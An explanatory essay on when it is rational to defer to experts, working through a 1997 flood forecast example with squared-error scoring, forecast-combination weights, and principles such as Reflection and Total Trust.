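# When it is rational to defer to sources you cannot check

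## What deference is and why nobody can avoid it

Deferring to a source means adopting its view, or letting it decide, because the view is the source's and not because one has followed the reasons behind it. People defer to doctors about a cough and to mechanics about a stalling car. In epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and rational belief, much of the recent work on deference uses probability theory to study when a person does better by adopting a source's opinion than by forming their own.

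Imagine someone who knows nothing about rivers and moves in early 1997 to East Grand Forks, a Minnesota town on the Red River of the North. In March, the US National Weather Service forecasts a spring peak of about 49 feet. Suppose that the newcomer's house would flood at 52 feet, and that a neighbour who lived through the record flood of 1979 expects the river to stay below that year's peak.

The river peaked at 54.35 feet, 5.35 feet above the outlook, according to the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*. At the other points along the river, the peak came within a foot or two of the outlook. The National Weather Service put the damage from the whole flood at about $4 billion, $3.6 billion of it in and around East Grand Forks and its twin town, Grand Forks. A newcomer who trusted the outlook was therefore badly wrong, but it's much less clear that they were unreasonable.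 The neighbour's guess was even further off, and someone who knows nothing about rivers had no better number to use instead.

### What counts as deferring

Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Deferring*, describes deference as adopting someone else's view over one's own independent view, or instead of spending the time to form one. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, offer a sharper test, under which a person defers to an expert if they would rather base any decision they have to make on the expert's opinions than on their own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney, which can be limited to certain questions. In their example, a person defers to the weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. They also prove that preferring the expert's opinions in this way is equivalent to expecting the expert's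 estimates to be more accurate than one's own, on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Two rival principles, Reflection and Total Trust, specify how closely one's own degrees of belief must then follow the expert's.

Learning from an argument is different from deferring. If a hydrologist explains each step from the snowpack to the height of the river, and the newcomer follows them all, the newcomer has the reasons as well as the conclusion. That belief would keep its support even if the hydrologist's degree turned out to be forged, whereas a belief held on the hydrologist's word would lose it. Real cases usually mix the two, because even a newcomer who can follow the arithmetic takes the snow measurements on somebody's word.

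Obedience differs from deference in that it governs what a person does and can leave their beliefs unchanged. A resident who leaves town because the mayor orders an evacuation may still think the river won't flood. Cotton-Barratt counts this as a kind of deferring too, "deferring to authority", and gives the example of someone who puts up a fire alarm because the boss, the client or the law requires it. Cotton-Barratt points out that confusing the two causes trouble when employees adopt an assumption so that a project can go ahead and later find that they believe it. The opposite confusion is to think that deferring to someone puts them in charge. Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *tools for deferring gracefully*, recommends treating the people one defers to as stewards of one's judgements, whose control one can withdraw at any time.

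Deferring to a view is hardest to distinguish from weighing it as evidence. Suppose the newcomer had a hunch of 45 feet, heard the forecast of 49 and settled on 47. The newcomer has given the hunch and the forecast equal weight. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, finds it hard to deny that expert testimony deserves at least significant weight. The controversial claim is that a layperson should set their own judgement aside entirely, which philosophers call preemption. Partial deference covers the range between the two. In Cotton-Barratt's example, a person is choosing between two jobs and their friends all prefer the second. The friends' opinion settles the choice if it was close and doesn't affect it otherwise.

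Deference doesn't require trust in the full sense. Dormandy's *Introduction* (2020), an overview of the philosophy of trust, repeats the old story that Immanuel Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his daily walk. They relied on him, but they would have had no cause to feel betrayed if he had overslept. People can defer to a river gauge in the same way. Honesty also matters when the source is a person, and even more when it is an organisation that gains from being believed.

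### How wrong one should expect to be

Credences help us say when the newcomer should defer. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80% sure that the river will reach 52 feet has a credence of 0.8 in that claim.

The usual way to score a credence is by its squared error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), the ideal credence is 1 in a true claim and 0 in a false one, and the penalty is the square of the distance from that ideal, so lower scores are better. A credence of 0.8 that the river will reach 52 feet scores 0.04 if it does (0.2 squared) and 0.64 if it doesn't (0.8 squared). The same measure works for quantities. The 1997 outlook missed by 5.35 feet, a squared error of about 28.6.

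Before the flood, nobody knows which score they will get, but they can work out the average they should expect. For the person whose credence is 0.8, it is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. This average is the credence's expected inaccuracy, as judged by the person who holds it.

Why square the error? With plain distance, a person at 0.8 would do better to claim certainty. Announcing 1 gives an expected miss of 0.2, whereas honestly announcing 0.8 gives 0.32. Squaring removes the temptation, because the false certainty then costs 0.2 on average against 0.16 for the honest number. In general, someone with credence p who announces the number x should expect a squared error of

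p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

The second term is the penalty for announcing something other than what one believes, and it is zero when x equals p. The first term depends only on how uncertain the person is, so it stays the same whatever they announce. It is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5.

The newcomer is in about that position. With no idea whether the river will reach 52 feet, the newcomer holds a credence of 0.5 and can be certain before the ice melts that this credence will miss the truth by 0.5. This is expected ignorance, which means that a reasoner expects, before learning the answer, that their unaided estimate will be far from the truth.

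The newcomer knows that their estimate of 0.5 is badly off but can't improve it, because they don't know whether it is too high or too low. Raising it to 0.6 would help if the flood comes and hurt if it doesn't, and the expected squared error would rise from 0.25 to 0.26. Lowering it to 0.4 would increase the expected error by the same amount. The fact that the estimate is probably wrong is not information about the river. If the newcomer could see that the estimate was too low on average, they would already have raised it.

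The rule constrains only the average change in a forecast, as Lewis (2023) shows in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. A rational person can sometimes predict which way their opinion will move, though people often claim otherwise. A forecaster who gives a politician a 60% chance of re-election should expect the next piece of news to be favourable more often than not. Favourable news might raise the forecast to 63%, and unfavourable news, being more of a surprise, might lower it to 54%. If favourable news is twice as likely, the average is still 60%. Likewise, the person at 0.8 about the flood has an 80% chance of being too low by 0.2 and a 20% chance of being too high by 0.8. These errors cancel exactly on average, so the person can predict the probable direction of the error but has no reason to change the estimate.

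How much a rational person will change their mind is also predictable, on average. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use the same quantity, p(1 − p), to measure uncertainty. They prove that if a rational person will eventually learn the answer, the squared changes in their credence along the way add up, on average, to their initial uncertainty. Someone waiting to see whether two coin tosses both come up heads starts with a credence of 1/4 and an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is heads, their credence rises to 1/2 and then moves to either 1 or 0, and the squared changes sum to 5/16 in both cases. If the first toss is tails, their credence drops straight to 0 and the sum is 1/16. The two first tosses are equally likely, so the average is 3/16.

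Real forecasters don't quite manage this. In data from more than three thousand forecasters on nearly 300 geopolitical events, Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement in beliefs than the reduction in uncertainty could justify.

The 1997 forecasts raise the opposite suspicion, that the forecasters were slow to accept what the river was doing. The National Weather Service later recounted that between April 14 and the evening of April 18, its forecasters raised the expected peak at East Grand Forks from 50 feet to 54, in steps of half a foot to a foot. If each revision were as likely to go down as up, even four upward steps in a row would happen only one time in sixteen. The forecasters may have been slow, but Lewis's argument is a reason for caution, because a skewed range of outcomes can produce a run like this even when forecasters respond promptly. Telling the difference takes a record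 of many forecasts.

Thinking more about the river, rather than about one's own ignorance, can improve an estimate if there is something to reason from, but the newcomer has very little. A number that tends to be high when a flood is coming and low when it isn't would help, and the weather service's job is to produce one.

### Why nobody escapes it

As Benson-Tilsen puts it in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), a person can become expert on almost any small set of questions, but not on most of the questions they care about at once. The newcomer could study hydrology instead of deferring about it, but after five years they would still have to take someone's word about vaccines and tariffs.

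In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig makes the classic case that this dependence is rational. He notes that he believes many things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, but has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe them. He argues that this is enough to make a belief rational, even for a layperson who hasn't done the research, couldn't do it, can't judge its quality and perhaps can't understand it. Otherwise we would have to call a very large share of beliefs in any complex society irrational, and say that people become less rational as their society learns more. A person who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with crude, untested beliefs.

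Scientists have to defer too, just as laypeople do. Hardwig's best example is a physics paper from the early 1980s, with 99 authors, that reported measurements of short-lived "charmed" particles. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The authors then split into five regional groups to search more than two million photographs, and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. One group, which handled about a third of the data, spent some 60 person-years on it. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in their own paper came about. They were all experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory in the ways the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

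Hardwig argues that checking all this would be pointless even for a physicist who lived long enough to do it, because a member of the team expected a better technique to supersede the result within three years. Scientists generally repeat one another's experiments only when the result is important and something about it looks wrong. Otherwise they cite the result and build on it.

Later philosophers have dropped one part of the argument. Hardwig held that the layperson has no evidence for the expert's claim, only evidence that the expert knows what they are talking about. Worsnip replies that this defines evidence too narrowly, since a reliable person's word is itself evidence for what they say. That seems right, but it does little to weaken Hardwig's argument. He anticipated the dispute and observed that the layperson's reasons, whatever we call them, depend on the expert's. A long line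 of people vouching for one another's forecasts gives us no reason to believe them if nobody at the end of the chain has looked at the river.

Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to believe an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. He adds that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test an argument whatever the motives of the person making it. When the best experts disagree, he thinks the layperson should suspend belief if possible. The newcomer may not be able to do that for long, because they have to decide whether to move the furniture upstairs.

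If people are going to defer anyway, the problem is how to do it well, and for the newcomer this raises four questions. The first is when expecting to be wrong justifies handing the judgement to someone else. The second is how uncertain to stay afterwards. A house that floods at 52 feet is safe if the outlook of 49 feet is exact, but in danger if it could easily be off by five. MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007) reported that the weather service had begun to stress the uncertainty of its predictions more strongly. The third question is whether to trust the agency or the neighbour who remembers 1979, when the newcomer can't judge either on the hydrology. The fourth is what to believe when no outsider can check a claim. If the owner of a dam upstream declares it sound based on instruments that only the owner may read, neither the newcomer nor the weather service can check, but the town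 still has to decide what to believe.

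## When expecting to be wrong is a reason to defer

The newcomer to East Grand Forks has a credence of 0.5 that the river will reach 52 feet, and knows that this will miss the truth by 0.5. That is a good reason to look for a better source, but not to adopt any particular source's view, which could be worse. A fortune-teller might be certain about the flood but no more likely to be right than a coin flip. Certainty has a squared error of 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, so a newcomer who copied the fortune-teller should expect a squared error of 0.5, twice the 0.25 from keeping a credence of 0.5. Copying an equally certain friend who is right 70% of the time would still be worse than keeping 0.5, with an expected squared error of 0.3. But the newcomer could benefit from the friend by holding a credence of 0.7 in whatever the friend predicts, which lowers the expected squared error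 to 0.21.

Whether to defer therefore depends on how accurate the available source is compared with the newcomer, and on the newcomer's chance of picking a good source. The less the newcomer knows about rivers, the easier it is for someone else to be more accurate, but the harder it is for the newcomer to tell a hydrologist from a crank.

### How much weight to keep on one's own estimate

The newcomer who had a hunch of 45 feet, heard a forecast of 49 and settled on 47 gave the two equal weight. Was that too much for the hunch? Suppose the hunch has a standard error of 10 feet, so that its average squared error (its variance) is 100, and the forecast has a standard error of 5 feet and a variance of 25. Suppose also that both are unbiased, which means that neither runs high or low on average. If the newcomer puts a weight of w on the hunch and 1 − w on the forecast, the expected squared error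 of the mixture is

w² × 100 + (1 − w)² × 25 + 2w(1 − w) × c.

Here c is the covariance of the two errors, a measure of how far they go together. It equals their correlation multiplied by both standard errors. The weight on the hunch that makes this expression smallest is

w = (source's variance − covariance) / (sum of the variances − 2 × covariance).

Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, trace the formula to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger on combining forecasts.

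If the errors are independent, their covariance is zero and the best weight on the hunch is 25/125, or 0.2. The newcomer should then expect a peak of 48.2 feet, with an expected squared error of 0.04 × 100 + 0.64 × 25 = 20. The forecast alone has an expected squared error of 25, so even a poor hunch helps a little. Splitting the difference at 47 feet gives an expected squared error of 31.25, which is worse than ignoring the hunch. When errors are independent, an even split is more accurate than the better estimate only if the worse one has less than three times its variance, and the hunch has four times the forecast's variance.

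But independent errors are rare. The newcomer's hunch may just be the weather service's forecast, half-remembered from the radio. Its error is then the forecast's error (variance 25) plus the error from misremembering (variance 75). The correlation between the hunch's error and the forecast's is 0.5, so their covariance is 0.5 × 10 × 5 = 25, and the best weight on the hunch is zero. Deferring entirely to the forecast is optimal here because the hunch adds only noise.

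If the correlation rises to 0.8, the best weight on the hunch is −1/3, and the best estimate is about 50.3 feet, higher than both the hunch and the forecast. The two now tend to miss on the same side, with the hunch missing by more, so a hunch below the forecast suggests that the forecast is too low. According to Radchenko and colleagues, forecasters usually replace negative weights with zero, which with two estimates means deferring to the forecast. They have a good reason, since a small mistake about the correlation can change the best weight a great deal. When Radchenko and colleagues tried other cut-offs on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, they often did better than with zero, sometimes by more than 10%. But they could tune the cut-off on a record of past forecasts, which the newcomer doesn't have.

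The newcomer doesn't know the standard errors either, and has to guess the weight. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that if the guess is right on average and unrelated to the two estimates, guessing increases the expected squared error by the variance of the guessed weight times the variance of the gap between the estimates. With independent errors, the variance of the gap is 125. A newcomer whose guesses at the weight are typically off by 0.2 therefore adds 0.04 × 125 = 5, which cancels the entire gain from keeping the hunch.

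The puzzle in that paper's title is that forecasters who estimate "optimal" weights from past data often do worse than those who take a simple average. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still describes the optimal weights as performing poorly in practice. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports extensive tests in which methods that ignored correlations beat methods that tried to estimate them. The newcomer's numbers show why. Ignoring a correlation that is really 0.5 means giving the newcomer a weight of 0.2 instead of zero, which raises the expected squared error only from 25 to 28. But using a weight of −1/3 when the errors are independent raises it from 20 to about 56.

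Simple averages do well among forecasters of roughly similar skill, so their success doesn't mean a newcomer should split the difference with a far more accurate source. More generally, a crude, fixed weight often beats a finely calculated one, and the sensible crude weight for the newcomer's own estimate is close to zero.

### Biased sources and badly chosen ones

Sources can also err consistently in one direction. A contractor who sells flood walls might know the river as well as the weather service does but always predict too high a peak. The contractor's expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. With a variance of 25, it reaches the newcomer's 100 when the bias is the square root of 75, or about 8.7 feet. If the contractor exaggerates by more than that, the newcomer would do better to stay with the hunch.

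Ignoring the contractor would still be wrong. A newcomer who knows how much the contractor exaggerates can subtract that amount from the contractor's estimate. A newcomer who knows only the size of a source's bias, and not its direction, can still use the weighting formula by adding the squared bias to the source's variance. If the contractor's bias is 8.7 feet and the errors are independent, the formula gives the two estimates equal weight. Their average then has an expected squared error of 50, half that of either estimate alone. A bias that the newcomer shares with the source does not change the weights, because it adds the same amount to the expected squared error of every weighted average of the two estimates.

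Picking the wrong source can do more damage. Suppose that a good source has an expected squared error of 25 and a bad one 400, while the newcomer has 100. If p is the chance of picking the good one, full deference pays only when

25p + 400(1 − p) < 100,

which requires p to be above 0.8. Somebody who picks well three times out of four should therefore keep their own estimate rather than adopt the chosen source's, even though a far better source exists and they will probably find it. The break-even chance is (bad − own) / (bad − good), so it rises as the bad source gets worse. If the bad source had an expected squared error of 1,000, the newcomer would have to pick well more than 92% of the time.

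Partial deference is less demanding. If the newcomer picks between the two sources by tossing a coin, the chosen source has an expected squared error of 212.5. If its errors are unbiased and independent of the newcomer's, giving it a weight of about a third still lowers the newcomer's expected squared error from 100 to 68. The newcomer can also raise the chance of picking well, for example by looking at past predictions or, as a short note called *Epistemic deference* suggests, by thoroughly checking a random part of the source's argument.

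### Deferring as a rule

Few people could quantify their own error or their source's, and there is evidence that they give their own opinions too much weight when they judge case by case. In an experiment reported in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, participants tended to average two estimates when both came from other people. When one of the estimates was their own, they often ignored the other, even though they had received identical feedback about past accuracy. In *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel call a person's own opinion one of the main obstacles to using other people's opinions well, and propose that decision makers suspend their own judgement.

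Deference can be justified as a heuristic, a rule that people follow because judging case by case takes too much effort or goes wrong too often. Some of the best evidence comes from bail hearings. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override a predictive algorithm's recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A ban on overrides would thus improve the decisions of nine judges in ten and worsen those of the rest. It would be better still to let only the judges who beat the algorithm override it, but identifying them requires a record of past overrides. The judges' own confidence is a poor guide, since presumably they all thought their overrides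 were right.

*Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives a more personal version of the rule. As a young reader, Alexander found *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, obviously correct. Then the rebuttals seemed obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who each had seemingly unanswerable evidence for incompatible theories. One traced Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit and another to a meteor strike. Alexander decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe about the ancient world and to ignore arguments against it, however good they sounded.

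Alexander defends this with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a credence on new evidence. The rule multiplies the odds of a claim by the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a reader has a credence of 5% in a strange theory about the Bronze Age and finds the case for it convincing. If the reader is convinced by 90% of true theories and 90% of false ones, being convinced is no evidence, and the credence should stay at 5%. If the reader is convinced by only 60% of false theories, the credence should rise to about 7%. An archaeologist who also starts at 5% and is convinced by 90% of true theories, but by only 5% of false ones, should rise to about 49% after finding the same case convincing.

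Alexander also overstates the conclusion. The calculation supports staying at 5%, but Alexander describes refusing to admit even the slightest possibility that the other person is right. Alexander restricts the rule to notoriously deceptive arguments in unfamiliar fields, but thinks less educated people should apply it much more widely. Readers can test whether they need the rule as Alexander did, by reading the best cases for several incompatible theories and seeing how many convince them, since if four do, at least three of those theories are false.

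In *Common sense as a prior*, Nick Beckstead proposes a rule that leaves more room for argument, which is to believe what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had one's evidence and were trying to be accurate. Its members should be trustworthy by signs that many people would accept, such as success in science or business, so that the coalition doesn't share one's own blind spots. Beckstead's rough guide is the top tenth of people with an Ivy League education or its equivalent. On a technical question such as the height of a river, those people would generally defer to the experts, and so should anyone following the rule. But a newcomer who had just seen water coming through the dike wouldn't have to wait for the coalition to hear of it, because sensible people who had seen the same thing would be worried too.

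Beckstead accepts the common objection that such people are often wrong, but replies that what matters is how reliable they are compared with the person thinking of disagreeing. Learning that the whole market is bad at pricing derivatives is no reason to trust your own price, unless you have grounds for thinking you are less prone to the same failing. The weighting formula gives the same answer for a shared bias.

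Beckstead also gives little weight to who wins an argument. The world's cleverest creationist would easily beat an ordinary high-school student in a debate about evolution, but the student should hardly change their mind, because they know that people on either side could beat them. For the same reason, Beckstead gives somewhat more weight to people's conclusions than to the reasons they offer. Villagers in Java treated night blindness by dripping the juice of roasted lamb's liver into children's eyes, then fed the children the rest of the liver, which they didn't consider part of the treatment. Liver is rich in vitamin A, so the remedy was good even though the villagers' explanation of it was wrong.

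### Unusual arguments that are correct

Both rules will sometimes lead people to dismiss an unusual but correct argument, as Alexander concedes. He says people who never learn to ignore persuasive arguments are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but only they can discover that something basic is wrong and spread the idea until others start to consider it.

This objection is weak for an individual who can't tell good unusual arguments from bad ones. If one in twenty is correct and they all sound equally good, someone who believes them all will be wrong nineteen times out of twenty. The objection is stronger if everybody follows the rule, because then nobody would find the correct argument. The obvious remedy is for people to drop the rule in the fields where they can tell the difference, though most people can do so in very few.

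Unlike Alexander's rule, Beckstead's lets someone believe a good unusual argument if it persuades a range of impressive people. This works only if the people who know the answer are willing to give it. In the comments on *Common sense as a prior*, the programmer Wei Dai describes a case in which they apparently weren't. The consortium behind Blu-ray discs paid several million dollars for a copy-protection system that one analyst expected to hold for ten years, and several film studios named the system as a reason for choosing Blu-ray over a rival format. Hackers broke it a month after the first discs that used it came out. Wei Dai suspects that most cryptographers privately thought such systems hopeless, but that the consultants who sold and checked this one had no reason to tell executives so.

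Wei Dai advises asking whether the consultants would have said so if the system had been easy to break. If they would have given the same reassurance either way, it is no evidence that the system is secure. This applies Alexander's test to a source instead of an argument, and an executive can use it without knowing any cryptography.

Beckstead replied that the executives lacked access to the experts' opinions, and that the rule may give a wrong answer in such a case even if no clearly better method is available. In the same comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, worried that people can adjust who counts as trustworthy after the fact until the rule yields the answer they wanted. He thought "take your best guess" would then be a more honest description of the rule. Beckstead answered that people should choose their signs of trustworthiness in advance and stick to them. Benson-Tilsen's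 *tools for deferring gracefully* similarly advises people to state what would make them stop deferring to a particular person, such as visible errors in that person's case or fake credentials. Conditions set in advance will miss some unforeseen cases, but people can't adjust them later to fit an argument they like.

Beckstead makes only narrow exceptions to deference. In a discussion headed *The intrinsic interest of the question of interpretation of quantum mechanics*, Beckstead is willing to depart somewhat from physicists' views on how to interpret quantum mechanics, partly because a "shut up and calculate" attitude has been popular among them. Beckstead would hardly depart from their views on quantum gravity.

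### When the stakes change the answer

A person can act on an argument without believing it. Suppose that trying an unusual business idea loses $1,000 if the idea is bad and gains $50,000 if it is good. Someone who thinks the idea has a 5% chance of being good should expect to gain $2,500 − $950 = $1,550, and can reasonably try it while thinking it will probably fail. Beckstead considers the rule weakest in cases like this, where the upside is large, the downside is small and the result is known reasonably soon. The same 5% chance would not justify giving up an effective medicine for an unusual alternative, because the likely harm is serious and may be irreversible.

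The size of a promised gain deserves as much suspicion as the argument for it. In the puzzle called Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for a small sum and promises a reward so enormous that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify paying. Anyone who acts on unlikely claims whenever the stated reward is big enough can be exploited by anyone who promises a big enough one. It is safer to decide based on the possible loss, which a person can often limit. Success stories are also a poor guide. Beckstead compares highly successful unconventional people to the gamblers who won the most. Those gamblers used risky strategies, but so did the gamblers who lost the most.

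High stakes can also make it worth becoming less ignorant. In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen argues that people working to prevent a catastrophe from AI deferred too much to Yudkowsky on strategy, and as a result put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous systems. Wei Dai replied that people who were going to spend their careers on the subject could have become experts on these questions first. Benson-Tilsen answered that even one of the questions would take at least a career. Whoever is right about that case, people deciding whether to defer should compare the source's judgment with the judgment they could develop before the decision is due, not just with the judgment they have today. Someone choosing a life's work may have years to learn, but the newcomer has only until the snow melts.

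Deferring has another drawback that squared error doesn't measure. *Dangers of deference* (2022) points out that an opinion taken from somebody else comes without the detail that produced it, so its holder can't update it correctly on new evidence. A newcomer who adopts the March outlook of 49 feet doesn't know how to adjust that number after a warm week in April. The newcomer can deal with this by returning to the source for updates. In 1997, one who did so would have heard the forecast rise to 54 feet before the river peaked.

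Adopting the forecast also doesn't settle what to do about the furniture. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard error of 5 feet, a forecast of 49 feet means the river has about a 27% chance of reaching 52 feet. Carrying the furniture upstairs takes an afternoon, and the newcomer can bring it back down in May.

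## What trusting an expert requires of your credences

A newcomer who decides to rely on the weather service still has to work out what to believe once the forecast arrives. The obvious answer is to copy it. If the service gives a 30% chance that the river will reach 52 feet, the newcomer's credence should become 0.3. Philosophers call this principle Reflection, and they often state it for all of an expert's credences at once:

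C(A | the expert's credences are P) = P(A), for every claim A.

Here C stands for the newcomer's credence, and the vertical line means "supposing that". Supposing that the expert's credences are P, the newcomer's credences should also be P.

Copying a good forecaster usually works well, but Reflection is seriously flawed as a definition of deference because nobody can satisfy it towards an expert who may be unsure of being the expert. Dorst and colleagues call such experts modest.

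### Experts who doubt themselves

Dorst and colleagues give an example with two possibilities, a and b. If a is true, the expert has a credence of 0.7 in a and 0.3 in b. If b is true, the expert has a credence of 0.4 in a and 0.6 in b. Their example is about evidence so ambiguous that even a rational person can't be sure what it supports, but the same numbers can describe two hydrologists. Suppose that either Ruth or Carl is the better judge of the river, and the newcomer wants to defer to whichever of them it is. Ruth is 70% sure that she is the better judge, and Carl is 60% sure that he is.

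Suppose that the expert's credences are Ruth's. That can only be true if Ruth is the better judge, so on that supposition the newcomer must be certain that she is. But Ruth is only 70% sure that she is the better judge, and Reflection requires the newcomer to match her credence. The newcomer's credence can't be both 1 and 0.7. The same problem arises with Carl, where it would have to be both 1 and 0.6.

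Reflection would therefore allow the newcomer to defer only to experts who have no doubts about themselves, and they are often the wrong people to pick. The same problem arises with physical chance. On some theories, chances are modest because they leave open futures in which the chances would have been different. Levinstein's *Accuracy, Deference, and Chance* (2023) proposes a principle for deferring to such chances.

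Gallow proves in *Local and Global Deference* that matching an expert's credences one claim at a time almost never avoids the problems of matching them all at once. The only exceptions are experts whose possible opinions run in a circle. With three possibilities, the expert might always give half their credence to the true one and half to the next, with the first following the third. Someone who gives each possibility a credence of one third can then match the expert on every single claim without matching the whole set. But this stops working once an irrelevant coin toss is added to the claims the expert has credences about, and Gallow concludes that philosophers can ignore the difference between the two kinds of matching.

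A more popular repair is New Reflection, which the philosopher Adam Elga defends in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle* (2013):

C(A | the expert's credences are P) = P(A | the expert's credences are P).

Under the revised rule, when the newcomer supposes that Ruth is the expert, he or she should adopt the credences Ruth would have if she learned that she was the expert. Both would then be certain that Ruth is the expert, which removes the contradiction. It also makes sense to give Ruth this information before copying her credences, because the newcomer has it under the supposition and Ruth lacks it.

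New Reflection also permits deference to people who are known to be wrong. In another example from Dorst and colleagues, either a or b is true, and the expert has a credence of only 0.2 in whichever it is. Ruth and Carl would fit this example if they both underrated themselves so badly that the better judge was 80% sure that it was the other one. The newcomer, who has no idea which of them is the better judge, has a credence of 0.5 in each. If the newcomer and the expert were both told who the expert was, they would both be certain of it, so the newcomer satisfies New Reflection.

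Yet the newcomer knows in advance that the expert will favor the false answer. The expert's credence in the truth is always 0.2, which gives a squared error of 0.64, against 0.25 for the newcomer, so the expert is always less accurate. Dorst and colleagues call such a person an anti-expert, and it seems absurd to say that the newcomer defers to one.

It is also not enough for the newcomer's credence to equal the average of the credences they think the expert might have. The anti-expert passes that simpler test, since 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5.

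### Handing over the decision

Dorst and colleagues instead start from how people use opinions to make decisions. Their test is whether the newcomer would rather base every decision on the expert's credences than on their own. The newcomer has to choose before hearing what the expert thinks. The expert supplies only the probabilities, and the newcomer's goals still determine what counts as a good result. A contractor who sells flood walls could therefore pass the test on questions about the river, even if the newcomer shouldn't trust the contractor with their money.

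The anti-expert fails this test, because the newcomer expects to break even by betting alone and to lose by letting the anti-expert bet. But a modest expert can pass it. Suppose that Ruth is 90% sure that she is the better judge and Carl is 80% sure that he is, while the newcomer is still at 0.5. Whichever of them is the better judge has a credence closer to the truth than the newcomer's. The newcomer should expect the expert's squared error to be 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.025, a tenth of their own, and so has good reason to let the expert decide. This expert would fail the averaging test, because the expert's credence in Ruth averages 0.55 and the newcomer's is 0.5.

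What does this preference require of the newcomer's credences? The answer is Total Trust:

the newcomer's estimate of X, supposing that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, must be at least t,

for every quantity X and every threshold t. If the newcomer learns only that the weather service expects a peak of 49 feet or more, the newcomer should expect at least 49 feet too. The same goes for ceilings, so learning that the service expects at most 49 feet should leave the newcomer expecting no more than that. Yes-or-no claims count as quantities that equal 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and a person's estimate of such a quantity is just their credence in the claim.

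The words "at least" remove the contradiction that made Reflection fail. In the original example, the expert can be at least 70% sure that Ruth is the better judge only if Ruth is the better judge. A newcomer who learns that the expert is this sure becomes certain of Ruth, and a credence of 1 meets the requirement of at least 0.7. A newcomer who learns that the anti-expert is at least 80% sure of Ruth can infer that Carl is the better judge. The newcomer's credence in Ruth then drops to 0, so Total Trust fails, as it should with an anti-expert.

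Total Trust is still demanding. Suppose the expert is either Ruth, who is 70% sure that she is the expert, or Carl, who is 40% sure that Ruth is. A newcomer who is 50% sure that Ruth is the expert can totally trust the expert, but one who is 90% sure can't, because that newcomer knows the expert is at most 70% sure. The second newcomer should also expect to be slightly more accurate than the expert, with an expected squared error of 0.09 against 0.097. Dorst and colleagues prove that, in general, the credences of anyone who totally trusts an expert must be an average of the credences they think the expert might have, so they can't hold a more extreme view than any the expert might hold.

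Each possible expert's credence must also be an average of what that person would think on learning that they were the expert and what the other possible experts think. Ruth would give herself 1 if she learned that she was the expert, and Carl gives her 0.4, so her actual credence of 0.7 meets the condition because it lies between 0.4 and 1. In the anti-expert case, Carl gives her 0.8, and her own 0.2 lies outside the range from 0.8 to 1. Experts may doubt themselves, but their doubts should move them towards the opinions of the other people who might be right, not past them.

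### Why trust, decisions and accuracy go together

Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust is equivalent to preferring that the expert make every decision. An example illustrates why someone who violates Total Trust would want to keep some decisions. Suppose the newcomer is thinking of buying a second-hand pump and would value it at only $40 on learning that the expert values it at $50 or more, which violates Total Trust. Now suppose somebody offers the newcomer either the pump or $45 in cash. An expert deciding for the newcomer would take the pump whenever they valued it at $50 or more, and in those cases the newcomer expects the pump to be worth $40. The newcomer would do better to take the cash every time and so wouldn't hand over the decision. (If the expert might value the pump at between $45 and $50, a cash offer closer to $50 has the same effect.) The converse, that anyone who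 satisfies Total Trust would hand over every decision, takes much longer to prove.

Dorst had earlier proposed a version of the principle that covered only yes-or-no claims, and conjectured that it would be enough. The later paper gives a counterexample, found with the help of a computer. Suppose the river can peak low, in the middle or high, and the newcomer gives these outcomes 17%, 56% and 27%. The expert's credences are 45%, 10% and 45% if the peak will be low, 15%, 70% and 15% if it will be in the middle, and 30%, 10% and 60% if it will be high. The newcomer trusts this expert on every yes-or-no claim about the peak. But suppose a bet pays $29 if the peak is low and loses $3 if it is in the middle and $13 if it is high. The expert would always accept it, expecting to gain $6.90, $0.30 or $0.60 depending on the case, while the newcomer expects to lose 26 cents. The newcomer therefore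 fails Total Trust, which also covers quantities such as the bet's payoff, because the newcomer's estimate of that payoff is lower than any the expert could have.

Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert to be at least as accurate as you are on every reasonable measure, meaning every measure that, like squared error, rewards honest estimates. If you would let the expert make every decision for you, you must expect this, because choosing a credence that will be scored for accuracy is itself a decision.

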